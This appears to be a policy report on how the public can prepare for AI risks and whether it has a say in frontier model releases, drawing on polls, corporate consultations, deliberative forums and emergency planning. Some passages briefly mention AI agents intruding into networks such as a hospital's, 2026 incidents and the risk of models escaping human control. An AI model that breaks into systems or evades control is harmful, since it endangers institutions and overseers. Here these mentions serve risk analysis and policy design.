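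Some brief interventions work better when people can use them right away. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. In a field test with 22,632 users, those who saw a video were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. Advertisements can reach people who would never enrol in a course, so even a small effect could be worthwhile. However, the test measured whether people could recognise the techniques in a quiz, which is easier than resisting them in an argument.

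Prior education also affects who benefits from training. In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested tips for spotting false news in the United States and India. The tips improved people's ability to distinguish mainstream from false headlines by 26.5% in an American sample and 17.5% among highly educated Indians online. They had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. A national programme that copied the American tips could therefore widen the gap between well-educated people and everyone else.

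Warnings can help if they are about the material people are reading. Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people true and false answers from language models. A warning that some answers might be inaccurate helped participants detect the false ones, without significantly reducing their trust in the true ones.

Warnings about deepfakes (realistic fake videos) have been less effective. In an experiment with 210 people, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2021) found that neither raising awareness nor paying participants for correct answers helped them spot deepfakes. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) ran two survey experiments in which warnings about political deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real videos. If voters learn to distrust every recording, politicians caught on genuine ones benefit.

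### Public warnings and emergency plans

A warning is more likely to stay useful if it tells people what to do rather than how to spot a fake. In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to imitate people's relatives, and advised families to agree on a secret word. This precaution still works against a better voice clone because the caller has to know the word. Hanging up and calling back on a known number also works however convincing the voice is. The warning's success depends on how many people agree on a word and remember to ask for it, which is harder to count than how many people see the warning.

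Government emergency plans have mostly treated AI as part of cybersecurity. In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rehearsed an AI security incident with companies and other agencies. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 told CISA to include AI in its instructions for responding to attacks. This approach should help if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, because the hospital needs to contain the intruder whether it is a person or a program. It may be less useful if thousands of copies of a model fail in different sectors at once and only the developer can stop them.

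The UK's National Risk Register has listed AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuing problem that can make other emergencies worse. The government can send an alert to phones in a chosen area, and it tested the system nationwide in September 2025. An alert could tell people to avoid a payment service or boil their water. They could follow it without ever having used AI or knowing that an AI system had caused the failure. An alert would reach few people if the same incident disabled the phone network, so local officials would still need radios and printed instructions.

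An emergency plan depends on someone recognising the emergency. An intrusion by an AI agent may look like an ordinary hack until the developer checks its logs, and European officials learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press. A useful plan would name staff at each developer whom officials can reach at night, and give those staff the authority to shut a model down.

### Who each method reaches

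| Method | People who use AI | Institutions | People who don't use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative deployment | Learn from the models they can afford | Learn if staff experiment and share the results | Bear some of the risk but get no experience |
| Lead time | Benefit when the services they use are safer | Benefit if they have early information, staff and money | Can be protected without doing anything |
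| Courses | Can learn useful skills, mainly at school or work | Benefit if staff change what they do | Rarely take part |
| Public warnings and emergency plans | Can follow specific advice | Can rehearse their response | Can be reached by phone, radio or post |

Suppose a scammer uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice and calls his retired grandmother, who has never used a chatbot, to ask for money. Other people's experience with AI helps her only if someone tells her about it, and she is unlikely to have taken a workplace course. A code word agreed with her family could protect her, and so could a bank that delays an unusual transfer and calls her back.

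Banks have more reason to build that protection if they share the loss. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule isn't specific to AI and doesn't cover transfers abroad, but it protects people who have never heard of voice cloning, and it will still apply when cloned voices improve.

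## Does the public have a say in release?

The public has almost no direct say in whether or when a frontier model is released. In polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted someone other than the developer to check powerful models before release. Companies have consulted thousands of people since 2023, but mostly about how AI should behave once it is in use. Elections, public comment and lawsuits give people some influence, though rarely over a particular launch.

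### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few want it to stop. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country had to develop it faster than China. Respondents wanted companies and the government to manage AI together.

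When Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems before release, 72% of Americans chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. Vigers and Lall also report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. METR's work at Anthropic comes close to the independent testing most respondents chose, but METR cannot stop a release.

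The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation, showed how much the alternatives in a question matter. It questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, just after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and just before the government suspended it. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
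|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety and security measures | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| Compulsory safety and security measures | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% |
| Compulsory government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by the government | Standards led by companies | 62% | 24% |

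Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was "no regulation", but fell to 21% when the alternative was compulsory safeguards. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure, and the two give very different impressions of public opinion.

Majorities of Democrats (70%), Republicans (62%) and independents (62%) supported compulsory review. Only half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred it, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When the institute asked about tests by federal experts and mentioned the risk of too much government influence, support was 59% overall, 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Distrust of the current government may explain some of that difference between the parties, since Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans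 about the government's ability to regulate AI.

These questions also describe different powers. The institute's "required review" would make a company submit its model, but the question didn't cover what would happen if the model did badly. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults taken on 18 and 19 June while Fable 5 was offline, 80% favoured letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported on a January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,228 people that asked about prior approval. The poll combined approval by a government board with other safety requirements, and 73% chose the package over no regulation, so the result can't show how many people wanted the board itself.

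People agree less about who should be in charge. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 28% said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% said state governments, 24% said Congress and 11% said the president, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The three government answers add up to 61%, almost the same as the 62% who preferred government-led standards in the June 2026 poll. Voters seem to want government involved but disagree about which part of it should be.

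To get more considered answers than polls usually record, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and showed them arguments for and against regulation. Majorities of 59–69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The question concerned systems used in areas such as hiring and banking, so the result is only indirect evidence of public views on frontier models.

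The AI Policy Institute mentioned slower innovation in its questions but did not specify how long the delay would be. Someone who supports a two-week review might oppose a two-year one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public participation in decisions about technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The group was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own through Polis, an online platform that sorts people into groups by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

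The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first model showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well in language and mathematics.

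An Anthropic experiment showed that public views could change a model without making it less useful. But Anthropic did not offer the resulting model to customers. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI began by paying others to design consultations. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners designed their own methods and chose their own participants, so the programme produced no single public view. One team found that 85% of its participants wanted policies to be updated regularly as AI's capabilities changed. Rappler reported that people who took part also became more likely to think the public could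 help guide AI.

For its next consultation, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains the method. Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. A model then ranked the same answers according to it.

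The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI chose the examples and used its own model to interpret the rules, which makes the agreement less impressive. The company acknowledged that the model had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. Company staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also raised a concern about legitimacy, since people may find it hard to understand a process that relies so much on automation.

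### Forums where people discuss the question

In a deliberative forum, people chosen to resemble the population learn about a question and discuss it before giving their views. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several with Meta. Participants fill in a survey, read arguments for and against each proposal, talk in small groups and question experts. They then take the survey again, so researchers can see whether their views have changed.

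Meta's first forum on generative AI, held in 2023, dealt with how chatbots should behave. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, plus a control group of 1,108 who did not deliberate (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Majorities in all four countries accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to one. A 2024 forum on AI agents had participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

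In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. After deliberation, 67.9% supported letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, 38.9% supported letting governments decide, and 23.9% supported letting companies decide (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). In workplaces and schools, 80.4% wanted the institution to set the rules. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support more than one. The organisers asked about the use of glasses that someone had already bought, not whether Meta should have sold them.

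That same month, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a forum on agents with 503 people from the United States and India, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part, so most of the companies that held back frontier models in 2026 were absent. Participants favoured agents for routine, low-risk tasks. They were more willing to allow medical or financial uses if the agent needed a person's approval before finishing.

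Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that the organisers asked how people should use agents and where users saw the most value. Those questions assume that agents will be available. Meta called the forum a possible blueprint for the industry but did not name any product decision that the forum had changed.

Belgium's government held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while the country chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss what role AI should play in Europe. Their recommendations were advisory. EU negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence the EU's most important rules on frontier models.

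| Consultation | Participants | Subject | Asked about release? | Known result | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | No | An experimental model, and one new principle for Claude | No |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Chosen by ten separate teams | Ways of setting rules for AI | No | Methods for later consultations | No |
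| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers a model should give | No | Some changes to the Model Spec | No |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | No | Unclear | No |
| Meta and Stanford, 2025 | 319 Americans | What AI glasses may record, and who decides how people use them | No | Unclear | No |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | How people should use agents | No | Unclear | No |
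| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 residents | AI's role in Europe | No | Recommendations to politicians | No |

### Public comment, hearings, votes and lawsuits

When a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, and respond to the significant points they raise. Governments have rarely asked the public about the release of AI models itself, but in February 2024 part of the Commerce Department requested comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and what the government should do about them. It received more than 300. In July it recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict their release for now.

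Public comment only helps if an agency asks for it. The Commerce Department did not ask for comments before it shut down Fable 5. The White House kept its review framework confidential, so the public could not comment usefully on it.

Outsiders had more influence on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations took part in the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts chaired the working groups, collected written comments and published three drafts before the final text.

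Participants had applied to take part, so they were not a random sample of Europeans. Campaign groups complained that model developers got extra meetings with the chairs. They also objected when the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to an optional one. The final Code requires developers to assess four named risks, and discrimination is not one of them. The public could follow the argument and comment on it, but the chairs decided what went into the text.

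Legislative hearings can reveal information that companies would rather not disclose. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard from AI companies and recently departed employees about the risks of AI, according to KSAT. The council cannot stop a national launch, though it can influence which systems the city buys. At San Francisco's hearing on driverless taxis, by contrast, the officials who listened to the public also voted on the permits.

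Voters can replace the politicians who write AI laws, but they also choose candidates based on many other issues. The Los Angeles Times reported that few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. The November 2026 elections may well lead to new rules, but it would be hard to tell from the results what voters think about how companies release models.

Lawsuits are more specific but usually come after someone has been hurt. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety tests to launch GPT-4o before a competitor's product. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Lawsuits can therefore pressure a company to change a product, and a court may examine how the company decided to release it.

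### A ban until the public agrees

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement would give the public a much larger role. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

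The condition applies to development, well before any release. That makes sense for people who fear losing control of a system during training or internal use, because a vote just before release would come too late. But the public would also have to judge a technology that nobody had yet built.

The statement does not define strong buy-in. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they had shown they could control it. This is good evidence that Americans want proof of control, but it does not show what they would accept as proof. A small majority in one country would also be a weak basis for a decision with worldwide consequences. Without a procedure for measuring consent, each side could claim public support.

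### How a consultation could affect a release

Belgium's German-speaking community already has a system that links public deliberation to political decisions. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for assemblies of citizens drawn by lot. The assemblies can't make law, but the regional parliament must discuss their recommendations and give reasons if it rejects one.

A similar arrangement for frontier models might work like this. The numbers are only an example:

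1. **Standing panel.** A public body draws 150 people by lot, pays them and trains them in advance. They serve for a year, and some of the seats change every few months.
2. **Trigger.** A developer notifies the body when it expects a model to cross a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level. Smaller updates do not need the panel.
3. **Question.** The panel considers who should get access first, what safeguards people should expect and what risks they would accept for the benefits. It hears from the developer, independent testers and critics.
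4. **Required response.** The developer or regulator must publish an answer to each recommendation before general release and explain any refusal.

A law could give the panel more power by letting it delay a release or require a regulator to reconsider it. A veto would be harder to justify, because even a perfectly random panel of 150 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. A vote of 55% to 45% could go the other way with a different panel. Requiring at least 60% would reduce that problem, but people who accept an invitation may still differ from those who refuse.

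The panel could have helped Anthropic decide which organisations got Claude Mythos Preview first. The company needed technical advice on which ones could fix flaws quickly, but choosing between hospitals, banks and water companies also meant deciding whom to protect first. The public had at least as good a claim to make that decision as Anthropic did.

### Would it be too slow?

A new assembly can take months to recruit, while OpenAI has launched major models about ten weeks apart. A standing panel avoids most of that delay. Its members could study general questions before a launch and meet for a weekend when a model neared a threshold. If the developer replied within two weeks, the process could fit within the 30 days allowed by the voluntary US review.

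The panel would still be too slow for emergencies. Officials who discover that a released model can help with an attack may need to restrict it that day. The panel could review the decision afterwards and recommend when to restore access. But if it only ever meets afterwards, it becomes another way to complain, so a law would need to define emergencies narrowly.

Secrecy is a bigger problem because the panel may need to know about unrepaired software flaws or tests for biological weapons. A small group of members with security clearance could see this information, but the rest would have to trust that group. The panel could instead set conditions without seeing the dangerous details. For example, it might recommend that hospitals get access first, or that general release wait until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work.

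### Can ordinary people judge it?

People learn from these forums, but more about some topics than others. In Meta's 2025 forum, the share of participants who correctly described frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who could define a hallucination (a false answer that an AI model presents as fact) rose from 38.4% to 55%. Correct answers about how models learn rose only from 40% to 47.2%, and the share who could identify the kinds of data that language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13.4%.

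Participants also changed some of their opinions. Opposition to glasses that record without the wearer's involvement rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, while support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. Other apparent changes are weaker evidence that opinions changed. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose by 7.3 percentage points, but many people who had been unsure had now chosen an answer. The average rating hardly moved, and the difference was not statistically significant.

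The control group could show how much of the change came from the forum, because news or taking the same survey twice can also affect people's answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the control group's starting opinions but not how they changed, which makes the before-and-after figures weaker evidence of the forum's effect.

These results are a good reason not to ask a panel to estimate the chance that a model will escape human control. A panel is better suited to deciding how much risk people should accept, who should bear it and who should benefit. Experts can explain what tests found, but they have no special authority over those choices.

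### Are companies consulting for show?

Companies have reason to consult the public on matters where they can easily accept the answer. Adopting a principle about disability rights disrupts a company's plans less than delaying a release by six months. In the consultations above, no company asked whether to release a model, though companies were making release decisions throughout this period. This supports the charge that companies consult for show, at least on release. The consultations still had some value, since OpenAI changed some of its rules and Anthropic tested a method that others can use.

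Forums may also make people more favourable to a sponsor's products. In Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, the share who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in every country after deliberation, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that participants in the forum on agents also used AI tools more afterwards. People may have learned about real benefits, or the discussion may have encouraged them to focus on those benefits. An advisory committee vetted the 2025 briefing materials, but 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

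An independent organiser would reduce this problem by choosing the questions, publishing the briefing papers and inviting critics as well as company experts. Stanford has already used its method on questions not tied to a single company. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. A forum on frontier releases could similarly examine a real proposal from a regulator.

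Government consultations can be for show too. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on a climate assembly's 149 proposals "without filter". He then rejected three, and his government weakened others. A written duty to respond would have set out in advance what he owed the participants, though it would not have forced him to accept the proposals.

### Whose public?

A panel in the United States would make recommendations about models used all over the world, and its views might differ greatly from those of people elsewhere. After Meta's 2024 forum, 83.1% of Indian participants said AI had a positive effect on their lives, compared with 47.2% of American participants after the 2025 forum. The forums covered different subjects and were a year apart, but the gap is large. A cautious American panel could delay a medical tool that people in India wanted, and an enthusiastic one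 could accept risks on behalf of people in other countries who had no vote.

Panels in several countries could consider the same question at the same time, as in the industry-wide forum. For a hosted model, a developer could then set different launch dates or safeguards in each country. Country-specific terms would not contain an agent that attacks computers abroad, or work for an open-weight release. In those cases, the panels would have to agree on common conditions or accept that the most permissive country would decide for the others.
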